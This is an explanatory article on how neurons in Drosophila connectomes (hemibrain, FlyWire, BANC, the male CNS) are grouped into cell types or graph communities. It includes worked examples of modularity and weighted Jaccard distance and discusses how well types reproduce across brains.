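# Cell types and graph communities as units for analysing fly connectomes

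## What are cell types and graph communities in a fly connectome?

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them, the contacts where one neuron passes a signal to another. The adult fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, has about 140,000 neurons in its brain and about 20,000 more in its nerve cord, the counterpart of the vertebrate spinal cord. Since 2020, several teams have mapped part or all of this system. A map of that size is too large to reason about neuron by neuron, so most analyses begin by sorting the neurons into groups.

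Fly researchers have used two kinds of group in particular, cell types and graph communities. A cell type is a set of neurons that researchers group together because they have similar connections, shapes or both. Members of a type need not connect to one another. A graph community is a set of neurons that an algorithm groups together because they connect to one another more densely than chance predicts. The two methods can divide the same brain quite differently, which raises the question of which division explains more.

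### From images to a graph

The hemibrain, published in 2020 in *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, was the first large map of the adult fly brain. Scheffer, Xu and colleagues cut the brain of one five-day-old female into slabs 20 micrometres thick and imaged 13 of them with electron microscopes at a resolution of 8 nanometres. Neural networks traced which points in the images belonged to the same cell, and other software found the synapses. People then spent more than 50 person-years correcting mistakes, such as places where the software had fused two neurons or broken one into pieces. The images take up more than 20 terabytes, and the resulting graph fits in 26 megabytes.

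In such a graph, each neuron is a node. An edge runs from neuron A to neuron B if A has at least one synapse onto B, and the edge's weight is the number of those synapses. A fly synapse usually has one sending site that faces several receiving cells, and Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) count each pair of sender and receiver as a separate synapse in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. The adjacency matrix represents the whole graph as a square table, in which the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the weight of the edge from neuron *i* to neuron *j*. The graph of the whole adult brain has around 15.1 million edges, fewer than one in a thousand of those possible, so almost all the entries are zero.

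Edge weight is a proxy for connection strength. It works better in flies than in mammals because fly synapses vary less in size and stronger connections have more of them. However, Scheffer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of how strongly each synapse acts.

Neither the hemibrain nor the whole-brain map includes electrical synapses, which the images do not resolve. Many chemical synapses are also missing. Dorkenwald and colleagues could attach 93.7% of the sending sites that their software detected to a finished neuron, but only 44.7% of the receiving sites, most of which sit on very fine twigs. These omissions lower the edge weights, while false detections raise them. To remove false detections, analysts usually set a minimum number of synapses per edge. A minimum of five reduces the 15.1 million edges to 2,700,513. Analysts choose this threshold before grouping the neurons,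 and it can affect the resulting groups.

### The main datasets

The hemibrain covers a little over half of the central brain, with about 25,000 neurons, 20 million synapses and 3 million edges. It leaves out most of the optic lobes (the visual parts of the brain) and cuts off many neurons at the edge of the imaged block.

Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024) describe FlyWire, a map of the whole brain of one adult female fly, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. More than half of the neurons lie entirely within the optic lobes. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (a companion paper by Schlegel, Yin and colleagues, 2024) provides the labels, including 8,453 cell types.

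The larval brain is far smaller than the adult brain. In *The connectome of an insect brain*, Winding, Pedigo and colleagues (2023) mapped the brain of a first-stage larva and found 3,016 neurons and about 548,000 synapses. Its size makes it convenient for testing methods that are difficult to run on the adult brain.

Two maps from 2026 each cover both the brain and the nerve cord of a single fly. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* presents BANC (Brain And Nerve Cord), a map of an adult female with 155,916 neurons at least roughly proofread. The BANC team gave 147,846 neurons a type label, mostly by matching them to earlier maps and the literature rather than defining new types. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, by Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026), presents the male CNS (central nervous system). This map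 holds 166,700 neurons in 11,710 types and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an announcement from MRC LMB, one of the institutes behind the project.

### Similar partners or dense connections

Scheffer and colleagues defined a cell type as a single neuron, or a group of neurons, with a very similar cell-body position, shape and pattern of connections. They called the boundaries between types inherently subjective, with "lumpers" and "splitters" disagreeing about where to draw them, and chose to split when in doubt. Schlegel and colleagues, who had data from more than one brain, proposed a stricter definition in which each member of a type must resemble some group of neurons in a second brain more closely than it resembles any other neuron in its own brain. Under this definition, the variation between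 animals limits how finely an analyst can split types.

A cell type can be very small. Of the types that Schlegel and colleagues matched across brains, 59% had just one neuron per hemisphere. A single neuron can't form a community, because a community is defined by the connections among its members.

The idea of a community comes from network science, which uses the same tools to study social networks, the web and metabolism. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, describes communities as densely connected groups of nodes with only sparser connections between groups. Researchers hope that each community performs its own function, somewhat independently of the rest of the network. Fortunato and Hric (2016), in *Community detection in networks*, call the search for communities an ill-defined problem, with no universal definition of a community and no agreed way to check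 whether an algorithm has found the right ones.

Some authors use "community detection" for both kinds of grouping. Scheffer and colleagues apply the term to any division of a network into nodes with similar connectivity. They name the stochastic block model as the best-known method, which groups nodes by their probabilities of connecting to every group. In the narrower sense, a graph community is a group of nodes with dense connections to one another. Winding and colleagues clustered the larval neurons by similarity of connections, and note that their clusters, unlike those from community detection, need not have dense internal connections. Their example is the olfactory projection neurons, which carry smell signals deeper into the brain along parallel channels. These neurons fall into one cluster because they have similar partners, even though they interact little with one another directly.

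If the rows and columns of the adjacency matrix are sorted by community, most of the weight gathers in square blocks along the diagonal. If they are sorted by cell type instead, the weight may gather in any block, on or off the diagonal, provided that neurons of one type have similar rows and similar columns. *The many facets of community detection in complex networks* (Schaub, Delvenne and colleagues, 2016) describes the extreme case, a network with two sets of nodes in which every edge runs from one set to the other. This network has no communities when they are defined by density, but it has two clear groups when nodes are grouped by the similarity of their partners.

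### Modularity

Most algorithms that look for dense groups need a score to tell a good division from a bad one. Counting the edges that cross between groups won't do, as Newman explains, because an algorithm can bring that count to zero by putting every node in a single group. Modularity avoids the problem by comparing the edges inside groups with the number that chance would put there. Schaub and colleagues write it for a network without directions:

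$$\text{modularity} = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{g}\;\sum_{i,j\,\in\, g}\left[A_{ij}-\frac{d_i d_j}{2m}\right]$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge between neurons *i* and *j*, or zero if there is none. The degree $d_i$ is the total weight of all edges at neuron *i*, and *m* is the total weight of all edges. The outer sum runs over the groups *g*, and the inner sum runs over all pairs of neurons in the same group. The inner sum includes each pair in both orders, so every edge counts twice and the formula divides by 2*m* instead of *m*.

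The term $d_i d_j/2m$ is the expected weight between *i* and *j* in a random network where every neuron keeps its degree. Cutting every edge in the middle leaves 2*m* loose ends, of which $d_i$ belong to neuron *i* and $d_j$ to neuron *j*. If the ends are then joined at random, each end at *i* meets an end at *j* with a probability of about $d_j/2m$, so the $d_i$ ends at *i* give an expected weight of about $d_i d_j/2m$. The correction matters in a brain because two neurons with thousands of synapses each will probably share some whether or not they belong to the same community.

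*Community detection in graphs* (2009) gives an equivalent form for calculation by hand. The score is the sum, over all groups, of the share of edges that lie inside the group minus the share expected by chance. The expected share is the group's total degree divided by 2*m*, then squared. A network treated as one group scores exactly zero. A positive score means that more edges lie inside groups than expected by chance, and a negative score means fewer.

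One known fault of modularity is that it can overlook small communities in large networks. Researchers have since proposed other scores, such as generalised modularity density, to correct for this.

### Eight neurons in two columns

In the fly's visual system, cell types and graph communities group neurons in completely different ways. Each compound eye has about 800 light-sensing units, which map onto about 800 columns of neurons in the optic lobe. The columns repeat much the same circuit. Some cell types, such as Mi4, consist of small neurons that each stay within a single column.

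Suppose two such columns each contain a chain of four neurons, in which P connects to Q, Q to R, and R to S. If we give every connection a weight of 1 and ignore its direction, we have eight neurons and six edges, so *m* is 6 and 2*m* is 12. Each P and S has a degree of 1, and each Q and R has a degree of 2. We can group the neurons by column, which gives two groups of four, or by type, which gives four groups of two.

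| Grouping | Group | Share of edges inside | Total degree | Expected share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By column | Column 1 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 6 | (6/12)² = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| By column | Column 2 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 6 | (6/12)² = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| By type | Both P | 0 | 2 | (2/12)² ≈ 0.03 | −0.03 |
| By type | Both Q | 0 | 4 | (4/12)² ≈ 0.11 | −0.11 |
| By type | Both R | 0 | 4 | (4/12)² ≈ 0.11 | −0.11 |
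| By type | Both S | 0 | 2 | (2/12)² ≈ 0.03 | −0.03 |

Grouping by column gives a modularity of 0.5, and no other division of these eight neurons scores higher. Grouping by type gives about −0.28, which is lower than leaving the network undivided. An algorithm that maximises modularity would therefore return the columns rather than the types.

This result does not count against the types, because modularity rewards connections inside groups and the two P neurons are not connected to each other. They also share no partners, since each contacts the Q in its own column. Their similarity is that each contacts *a* Q. To see this, an analyst has to count partners by type rather than individually, in a list called a connectivity feature vector, which requires some types to start from. The direction of connections also matters, because without it each chain looks the same from both ends and connections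 alone could not distinguish P from S.

Both groupings are correct. Columns group neurons that exchange signals with one another, and types group neurons that hold the same position in the circuit. Adding columns widens the gap between the two scores. With 800 separate columns, grouping by column would score about 0.999, while grouping by type would stay at −0.28 and still need only four groups.

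Real columns are less separate than these. Dorkenwald and colleagues show that some neurons spread over several columns and others span nearly all of them, connecting the columns to each other. A community algorithm run on the actual optic lobe may therefore return groups that don't match the columns.

### Four tests

Whether cell types or communities are "more explanatory" depends on the purpose of the grouping. Schaub and colleagues point out that no grouping method performs best on every network, and that nobody can judge a method's usefulness without knowing why the researcher wants the groups. Researchers have at least four reasons to group the neurons in a fly connectome, and each gives a way to test a grouping.

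The first is recurrence in other brains. A group that exists in only one fly may be an accident of that fly's development or of the reconstruction. Schlegel and colleagues recommend treating every type proposed from one brain as a prediction to test in a second brain. Analysts can treat communities the same way.

Second, grouping neurons compresses the graph. Merging all neurons of a type into one node turns the 131,811 typed neurons of FlyWire into a graph of 8,453 nodes, which is easier for people and computers to handle. Since merging more neurons always makes a graph smaller, compression should be judged by how much of the wiring it preserves. In the eight-neuron example, merging by type keeps the chain P, Q, R, S and loses only which P contacts which Q. Merging by column leaves two nodes with no edge between them and loses the order of the chain.

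The third test is whether knowing a neuron's group helps predict its activity or function, such as when it fires, what it responds to or what it does for the animal. Synapses provide only anatomical evidence, so this test needs neural recordings or behavioural data from outside the connectome. It also matters to modellers, because neurons in a good group can share parameters in a simulation.

The last is usefulness to experiments. To learn what a group of neurons does, a biologist has to find the neurons in a living fly, label them and switch them on or off. *Drosophila* researchers do this largely with genetic lines that drive a chosen gene in a limited set of neurons, often neurons of similar shape. They can readily experiment on a group that matches one of these lines, whereas a group that matches none may be just as real but of little use in experiments.

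The tests are not equally neutral. Schlegel and colleagues' definition of a cell type requires a match in another brain, so types that meet it pass the recurrence test partly by construction. A fair comparison has to count how many proposed types failed, or use types defined in one brain before anyone looked at another. Modularity favours communities because it measures what community algorithms are designed to maximise, so it cannot serve as a fifth test.

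In the two-column example, whether column or type is more useful can depend on the experiment. If an experimenter shines a spot of light on the part of the eye that feeds column 1, they can predict which four neurons are likely to respond from the column but not from the type. The type is more useful for predicting the order in which the neurons respond, or how the response changes along the chain. A genetic line used to silence the Q neurons will probably reach the Q in both columns, because such lines follow the type of cell and not its place in the visual field.

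## How are neurons sorted into cell types by their connections?

Counting a neuron's partners by type requires some types to start from. In *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system*, Matsliah, Yu and colleagues (2024) based their first types mainly on the shapes of neurons, then used connections to correct them. In the right optic lobe of the FlyWire brain, about 38,500 neurons have at least 95% of their synapses inside the lobe. The team sorted these neurons into 227 types.

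### Starting from shape

Volunteers from fly laboratories first labelled neurons of well-known types. Players of Eyewire, an online neuron-tracing game, joined them, using a visual guide based on the published anatomy. Image analysts at Princeton then labelled most of the remaining neurons and identified new types. All three groups relied mainly on a neuron's shape, its position and the layers in which it branches. They also had software that suggested neurons connected to similar partners, so the initial types were already partly based on connections.

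This approach failed where neurons of different types looked alike. Experts struggled to sort Tm5 neurons into the three types known from earlier work. The neurons' connections later suggested that there were six.

### Counting partners by type

For each neuron, Matsliah and colleagues counted the synapses it sends to and receives from each cell type. These counts form a feature vector with 2*T* entries for *T* types, or 454 entries for the final 227 types.

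Counting by type is necessary because neurons of one type may share no individual partners, as in the two-column example. Two L1 neurons in distant columns contact different Mi1 neurons, but both have a large count in the entry for Mi1.

Nern, Loesche and colleagues (2025) give the same reason for counting by type in *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system*, which sorts about 53,000 neurons in the optic lobe of a male fly into 732 types. Their list is longer partly because it includes neurons that link the lobe to the rest of the brain. In their experience, the method is useful even when only a minority of neurons have names, and becomes more accurate as more are named.

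### Weighted Jaccard distance

To compare two feature vectors *x* and *y*, Matsliah and colleagues used the weighted Jaccard distance:

$$d(x,y)=1-\frac{\sum_t \min(x_t,y_t)}{\sum_t \max(x_t,y_t)}$$

For each entry *t*, the numerator takes the smaller of the two counts and the denominator takes the larger. The distance is 0 if the vectors are identical and 1 if they share no partner type. Suppose three neurons have the following synapse counts with four partner types.

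| | From type A | From type B | To type C | To type D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 20 | 5 | 30 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 15 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Neuron 3 | 5 | 20 | 0 | 30 |

For neurons 1 and 2, the smaller counts add up to 15 + 5 + 25 + 0 = 45 and the larger ones to 20 + 5 + 30 + 5 = 60, so the distance is 1 − 45/60 = 0.25. For neurons 1 and 3, the sums are 10 and 100, so the distance is 0.90. For neurons 2 and 3, the sums are 15 and 90, so the distance is about 0.83. Neurons 1 and 2 are good candidates for a single type because the distance between them is the smallest.

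The team found that when most entries are zero, Jaccard distance worked better than cosine similarity, a common alternative that compares only the proportions of the counts. Jaccard distance on raw counts also depends on their total, so incomplete tracing can increase the distance between two neurons of the same type. For example, a neuron with exactly half of neuron 1's synapses in every entry would be at a distance of 0.5 from it.

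### Splitting, merging and repeating

The next step is hierarchical clustering with average linkage. The algorithm starts with every neuron in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two clusters whose members are closest on average. In the example, neurons 1 and 2 join at a distance of 0.25, and neuron 3 joins them at about 0.87, the average of its distances to the two. These joins form a tree, and cutting it at any height between 0.25 and about 0.87 leaves two clusters.

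Matsliah and colleagues used this algorithm to revise doubtful types rather than to sort all the neurons from scratch. They tried to split a type if the image analysts doubted it, if it had suspiciously many neurons, or if its feature vectors were widely scattered. They considered merging types if two had very similar connections, or if a type left large parts of the visual field uncovered.

Each change to the types alters the feature vectors of other neurons, so the team recomputed the vectors and repeated the process. For example, splitting Tm5 replaces the single Tm5 entry in every vector with several. Neurons that seemed alike when they all contacted "Tm5" may mostly contact different kinds of Tm5, which would be a reason to split them too in the next round.

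### The 227 types and two checks

The final list has 28 types with more than 720 neurons each, 16 types with a single neuron, and 183 in between. Over half of the types were new. A table of connections between individual neurons would have about 1.5 billion entries, while the type-to-type matrix has 51,529. Matsliah and colleagues then grouped the types into proposed subsystems for motion, objects and colour.

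To check the types, the team computed a centre for each one by trimming extreme values and averaging its feature vectors, then found the centre nearest to each neuron. 98% of neurons were nearest to the centre of their own type. The team reviewed a sample of the others by hand, found that most were human errors, usually from inattention, and corrected them. They estimate that between 98% and 99.9% of their assignments are accurate. This figure measures how well the neurons fit the list of types, and a poor list could do equally well. For example, if every neuron were assigned to a single type, they would all be nearest to that type's centre.

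The other check was to look for short rules that pick out each type. One such rule selects any neuron that receives a connection from a Tm9 neuron and makes connections onto an Am1 neuron and an LPi15 neuron. Of the neurons that satisfy it, 99% belong to type T5b, and it finds 99% of all T5b neurons. The search allowed up to five input types and five output types per rule, and the rules it found use five partner types on average. They exist for all but three of the types, with an average F-score of 0.93. (The F-score combines the share of selected neurons that are correct with the share of correct neurons that the rule selects, and its maximum is 1.)

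These rules are better evidence than the reassignment test, because an arbitrary group of neurons would probably have no short description. Matsliah and colleagues tested this by randomly swapping the types of a small fraction of neurons, and the best rules became substantially worse. In the male optic lobe, Nern and colleagues found that the five strongest connections are enough to distinguish more than 99% of types, but don't reliably classify individual neurons.

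### Where shape and connections disagree

Dm8 neurons receive signals from the photoreceptors that the fly uses for colour vision. Matsliah and colleagues split them into Dm8a, which connects to Tm5a, and Dm8b, which connects to Tm5b. Both types are highly selective in these connections, but they are difficult or impossible to tell apart by shape. Molecular studies had already divided Dm8 into two types by whether the neurons express a particular protein. It is uncertain whether those types match Dm8a and Dm8b. Dm8a and Dm8b are about equally common, while the molecular types should be present in clearly unequal numbers.

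Neurons that look different can also belong to one type if their connections are similar. Most TmY14 neurons send an axon into the central brain, but in some the axon turns around on the way and ends in the medulla, a region of the optic lobe. The axon has few synapses in either case, so both forms have similar feature vectors and the team kept them as one type.

A few Tlp4 neurons have an extra branch in the medulla, where Tlp4 neurons normally have none. The branch makes them look like another type, Y11, and the people who labelled neurons by shape had classified them as Y11. But the branch makes few synapses, and the neurons' other connections match those of Tlp4, so Matsliah and colleagues reclassified them as Tlp4.

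An odd branch can accompany a real difference in connections. The team split the Li11 neurons into two types because they have different partners within the optic lobe. One type also has a small projection into the central brain, with few synapses, which on its own might have been dismissed as an accident of development.

Connections alone don't separate some cell types well. The clustering used by Nern and colleagues had trouble with pairs such as Dm6 and Dm19, which have similar connections. Nern and colleagues kept Dm6 and Dm19 as separate types because they differ in the size of their branches and the position of their cell bodies, and because biologists have genetic lines that label one without the other.

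### NBLAST and CBLAST in the hemibrain

Scheffer and colleagues relied more on shape when they sorted the hemibrain's neurons into types. They first grouped neurons by the bundle in which their fibres leave the cell bodies, because neurons in one bundle descend from the same stem cell. They found 192 bundles on the right side of the central brain. Within each bundle, they clustered the neurons using NBLAST, an algorithm that scores how similar two neurons are in shape and position.

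Scheffer and colleagues then refined the clusters with CBLAST, a tool they built to compare how neurons distribute their inputs and outputs among types. CBLAST plots the neurons by similarity of connections, an expert uses the plot to adjust the groups, and the tool recalculates. This repeats until the groups stop changing. The team preferred CBLAST to a stochastic block model partly because experts can understand and correct the result, which matters when many neurons extend beyond the imaged block.

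The team counted 5,229 types by shape and 5,609 once they added distinctions in connectivity, an increase of only 7%. For example, they used connectivity to separate PEN1 from PEN2, two types in the fly's navigation circuit that have very similar shapes but different inputs. Earlier recordings had shown that their activity also differs.

The increase is small partly because neurons of the same type in the central brain usually lie close together and look alike, so shape identifies types well there. It is also small because Scheffer and colleagues kept neurons with distinguishable shapes in separate types even if their connections were similar. Matsliah and colleagues would often merge such neurons, as they did with TmY14, so a "cell type" is not quite the same unit in the two maps.

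Later projects also combined the two kinds of evidence. For the male CNS, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male* describes using NBLAST to match distinctive neurons to earlier maps, then comparing the remaining neurons by their connections to the matched ones. The finest distinctions often required connections. The BANC team automated a similar sequence, using NBLAST to narrow the choice of types and connections to choose among them. Schlegel and colleagues, working separately from Matsliah and colleagues, typed the neurons in both of FlyWire's optic lobes through repeated rounds of connectivity clustering and manual review.

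### Types defined by other types

All of these procedures define types partly by reference to other types. Scheffer and colleagues acknowledge this "circular requirement" in CBLAST. They deal with it by starting from provisional groups, based on shape or on the brain regions where a neuron has its inputs and outputs, and improving them in rounds.

An analyst recognises Dm8a and Tm5a partly by their connections to each other. This circularity would be a serious problem if mistaken types could support each other, but the selective connections between Dm8a and Tm5a have to be in the wiring already. If someone divided the Dm8 neurons and the Tm5 neurons into halves at random, each half of Dm8 would contact both halves of Tm5 about equally, which would give the next round of clustering no basis for keeping the division.

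Sorting can even start with no types. In the two P–Q–R–S chains from the earlier example, this time with the directions kept, all eight neurons start in one group. Each P has one output and no input, each S has one input and no output, and each Q and R has one of each. These counts separate the neurons into three groups, with Q and R together. Counting partners by group then separates Q from R, because each Q receives input from the P group and each R does not. Another round changes nothing, which leaves the four types P, Q, R and S.

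Mathematicians call such a grouping an equitable partition, in which all nodes in a group have the same number of connections to any given group. The method fails on a real connectome because almost no two neurons have exactly the same counts, so nearly every neuron would end up in its own group.

### NTAC

Schwartzman, Jourdan and colleagues (2025), in *Connectivity Is All You Need*, adapted this idea to noisy data. Their method, NTAC (Neuronal Type Assignment from Connectivity), uses only the graph, not the neurons' shapes. One version starts with some labelled neurons, called seeds, and another starts with none.

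The seeded version of the algorithm first gives all unlabelled neurons the same arbitrary label. It then builds a feature vector for every neuron from the current labels and gives each unlabelled neuron the label of the nearest seed by Jaccard distance. The new labels change the vectors, so the algorithm repeats these two steps, 15 times in the tests.

The unseeded version begins with one cluster and adds others one at a time. At each step it finds the neuron that, as the centre of a new cluster, would most reduce the total distance between neurons and their cluster centres. It adds that neuron as a seed, runs the seeded version, and then replaces every seed with the neuron closest to the middle of its cluster. It stops when it reaches the number of clusters the user has chosen.

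With 2% of neurons labelled, seeded NTAC assigned over 95% of the neurons in the visual system to the right type within minutes on an ordinary computer. JAIST, the Japanese institute that led the work, gives the figure as over 90% in *Can Synaptic Connectivity Alone Reveal Neuron Types?* (2026), its press release for the journal version. The central brain is harder because it has more than 4,000 types, most of them with very few neurons. There, NTAC reached 87% accuracy with 80% of neurons labelled, and NBLAST did about as well. In every region, the right type was among NTAC's five best guesses more than 90% of the time.

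Without labels, NTAC reached about 70% in the visual system and 75% on the neurons within the right optic lobe. Clustering the same optic-lobe neurons by their NBLAST scores gave less than 10%. Schwartzman and colleagues also report 52% for the whole brain, a figure repeated in the press release, but they write in a figure caption in their preprint that they omitted the whole-brain runs because these would take too long.

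The unseeded result is good evidence that the wiring contains most of the information needed to recover the types in the optic lobe. Several details make the accuracy figures less impressive than they sound, though:

- **Source of the labels:** "Accuracy" means agreement with types that people had already assigned. For FlyWire's optic lobes, those types came from Matsliah and colleagues, who had refined them with the same Jaccard distance on the same kind of vector. NTAC therefore has an advantage over NBLAST in this comparison.
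- **Number of types:** Schwartzman and colleagues set the number of clusters in the unseeded version to the number of known types. A team with a new brain would not have that number. The preprint does offer some help, since the partition with the lowest total distance was usually close to the most accurate one.
- **Common types:** The score counts neurons, and the 28 largest types contain more than half of the neurons within the optic lobe. A method could get most of the rare types wrong and still score well.

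Shape can still be informative in the optic lobe, despite NBLAST's poor result. NBLAST compares position as well as shape, so it gives a low similarity score to two neurons of the same type at opposite ends of the visual field. Nern and colleagues instead recorded how each neuron's synapses are distributed by depth, which is much the same wherever the neuron sits. Clustering medulla neurons by this measure scored 0.87 for keeping members of a type together, compared with 0.90 for clustering by connections.

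NTAC also needs most of the graph, and it makes errors at the edges of partial maps, where partners are missing. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* states that methods of this kind need an example of every type and perform poorly when the reconstruction is incomplete. Even so, JAIST reports that NTAC has labelled thousands of neurons in BANC.

### When to stop splitting

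Iteration can make a set of types consistent, but more than one set can be consistent, so the connections alone do not determine which set to use. In the two-column example, the four types P, Q, R and S are consistent. So are eight types with one neuron each, since the P in column 1 contacts only the Q in column 1.

Scheffer and colleagues split doubtful cases into separate types because a wrong split is easier to repair than a wrong merger. If two types later prove to be one, researchers can merge the names and reread older studies as studies of part of the merged type. But when a single type turns out to be two, nobody can tell which of them the older studies examined. The drawback of splitting is that many hemibrain types proved hard to find again in a second brain.

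Matsliah and colleagues used a more specific rule based on coverage of the visual field. A fly presumably needs to process every part of the image in a similar way, so the neurons of one type should together cover the whole field fairly evenly. When clustering suggested dividing a type in two, the team looked at where the neurons of each half were. They accepted the split if both halves covered the whole field, or if one did and the other covered only the upper part. They rejected the split as noise if the neurons of both halves were scattered at random. They also rejected it if one half covered only the upper part of the field and the other only the lower part, and treated the difference as variation within a type.

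The rule against dividing a type into upper and lower halves does much to keep types distinct from communities. Neighbouring neurons tend to connect to one another, so if partners are also divided by position, neurons in the upper field will have different partners from those in the lower field. Without the rule, an analyst could keep splitting until the "types" were local patches of the optic lobe, or single columns as in the example. Applying the rule merges the example's eight one-neuron types back into four.

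Matsliah and colleagues regard good coverage as independent support for their types, because the feature vectors contain no coordinates. This argument is fair for a split that clustering proposes before anyone looks at positions, but weaker for the final list, because the team used coverage to decide which splits to keep.

Dm8 and Tm5 also seem to break the coverage rule, since the neurons in their subtypes appeared to be randomly placed. Matsliah and colleagues suggest that the positions may follow two kinds of column, called pale and yellow, whose photoreceptors respond to different colours. They could not check this because their software had missed too many photoreceptor synapses. In the male fly, however, Nern and colleagues found that Dm8a and Dm8b form two overlapping mosaics, as the rule requires.

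Coverage is of little use in most of the central brain, because there is no comparable map of the visual field there and many types have one neuron per hemisphere. Even in the optic lobe, coverage cannot always settle whether a single unusual neuron is its own type. Matsliah and colleagues found one that filled all of one region, the lobula, and had a smaller set of branches in the neighbouring lobula plate. They first dismissed it as a developmental accident and left it off the list, but made it a type, Li29, after finding a matching neuron in the fly's left optic lobe.

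## Do the same cell types appear in other flies?

Li29 became a type because the fly's left optic lobe contained a neuron matching the one on the right. Finding the same type in a second fly is a harder test, because the two halves of one brain share the same genes and developed under the same conditions. Schlegel and colleagues ran this test on the hemibrain's types, about 90% of which were new and came from a single hemisphere of one fly. They treated each type as a prediction that both hemispheres of the FlyWire brain would contain a distinct group of neurons with the same properties.

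### Searching for 5,235 types

Schlegel and colleagues tested the hemibrain types that were based on shape, without the later distinctions in connectivity. By their count there were 5,235.

They warped the hemibrain neurons into FlyWire's coordinates and used NBLAST to compare their shapes with those of about 84,000 FlyWire neurons. They then took 237 hemibrain neurons, with NBLAST scores ranging from poor to excellent, and checked by eye whether the five best candidates for each included a plausible match. From this sample they estimated that 99% of hemibrain neurons have a counterpart of closely similar shape in FlyWire.

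To confirm the types, an expert must find a lookalike for each neuron in the other brain and be able to tell the neurons that match one type from those that match neighbouring types. The team compared the candidates on screen and accepted only the matches they were confident in. These matches gave them type names common to both brains, which they needed before they could compare connections across brains and settle harder cases.

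| Result in FlyWire | Hemibrain types | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found unambiguously | 2,920 | 56% |
| Found after merging or splitting | 664 | 13% |
| Not found | 1,651 | 32% |

The team had to merge about 7% of the types with others. For example, it combined SIP078 and SIP080 because the boundary between them disappeared when it looked at neurons from both brains. It had to split about 5%, in some cases because the edge of the hemibrain block had cut off the part of the neuron that distinguishes the types. These changes turned the 3,584 types that the team found into 3,643.

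### Why a third of the types were missing

Almost every neuron had a counterpart, so missing neurons cannot explain the missing types. Damage at the edges of the hemibrain explains some of them, since matching worked much better for neurons entirely inside the block, but Schlegel and colleagues concluded that the damage was not the main cause.

They often ran into what they call "daisy-chains". Suppose the hemibrain list has four types, A, B, C and D. A resembles B, B resembles C, and C resembles D, but A and D are too different to be one type. If the neurons in a second brain fill the same range without gaps, nobody can find a clear boundary between A and B, or between any other neighbouring types. The only safe choice may be to merge all four. The team mostly left such cases unmatched until more brains became available.

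When they clustered the unmatched neurons from both brains by their connections, the clusters separated neurons of the same hemibrain type and grouped neurons of different types. This undermines Scheffer and colleagues' reason for splitting types in doubtful cases, which was that a later analyst could always merge the pieces. Merging works only if no piece contains neurons of different types. If the true types are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, but an analyst has divided the neurons into {1}, {2, 3} and {4}, no merger of those groups will recover the true types.

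The types that depended on connections reappeared far less often. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* (Schlegel, Yin and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the FlyWire study, reports that the hemibrain team had used CBLAST to split 257 of the shape types into 639 finer ones. (The published paper gives 640.) Only 14% of these finer types turned up again in FlyWire. That figure may be somewhat too low, because the FlyWire team stopped by default once they had matched the shape type. But they adopted that default because the finer types had proved so hard to reproduce.

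Repeated rounds of clustering can only find selective connections that exist in the wiring, but some of these may be there by accident. Two neurons of the same type will differ in some of their partners, and in a single hemisphere this looks just like a difference between types. Schlegel and colleagues write that even experts may find it very hard to tell the two apart with only one dataset. They found that a neuron's shape is a more robust guide to its type than its connections, although sometimes a less precise one.

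### A definition that needs a second brain

Their solution was to make variation between animals part of the definition. Each neuron in a type must have closer matches in another brain than in its own. To apply this, the team pooled the neurons from the hemibrain and both FlyWire hemispheres and built a single clustering tree, or dendrogram. They then looked for the smallest clusters that met two conditions:

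1. The cluster contains neurons from all three hemispheres.
2. It contains roughly the same number from each.

Suppose each hemisphere has two similar neurons, and the hemibrain team has called its two type A and type B. If the distinction is sound, each hemibrain neuron will be closest to one neuron in each FlyWire hemisphere. The tree will then have two branches of three neurons, both of which meet the conditions. But if the two hemibrain neurons are closer to each other than to anything in FlyWire, they join first. Their cluster fails the conditions because it has two neurons from one hemisphere and none from the others. The smallest cluster that meets them may then be all six neurons, which makes A and B one type.

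This gives an analyst a reason to cut the tree at a particular height, which a single brain does not provide. It works because a connectome contains every neuron in the region. In a random sample, a counterpart could be missing just because nobody collected it.

To measure the distances between neurons, the team counted each neuron's synapses with types already identified in all three hemispheres and compared the counts by cosine distance, which is unaffected if one map has uniformly more synapses than another. For groups of neurons whose members should overlap in space, they added the NBLAST distance.

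The second condition is less suitable for types whose numbers really vary between flies. Applied strictly, it would reject a type with twice as many members in one fly as in another, and the first condition would reject any type found only in males. Experts reviewed the clusters by hand and used the rule as a guide, so it did not decide every case.

### Three examples

AOTU063 has six neurons in each of the three hemispheres. All 18 form one group by shape but two by connections. Each of the two groups has the same number of neurons from every hemisphere, so Schlegel and colleagues concluded that the type should be split. Most distinctions of this kind failed when they came from the hemibrain alone, but connections are good evidence for a split if the same difference appears in more than one brain.

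The team then retyped two large groups of neurons in the fan-shaped body, part of the fly's navigation centre, without using the hemibrain types. The first group, FC1–3, has 357 neurons that sit side by side in columns. Because neurons of the same type lie in different places, the team grouped them by connections alone, which gave seven types. Five corresponded to single hemibrain types, and the other two each combined several hemibrain types.

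The second group, FB1–9, has 897 neurons that run across the columns, and neurons of the same type lie almost on top of one another. For this group, the team used both shape and connections to define types, and found 114 where the hemibrain list had 146. Of the new types, 44% matched one hemibrain type exactly, 11% came from splitting a type and 12% from merging types. The remaining 33% mixed neurons from several hemibrain types in ways that no simple split or merger could produce. Closer inspection might recover a few of the missing hemibrain types, but the team expects most to need retyping.

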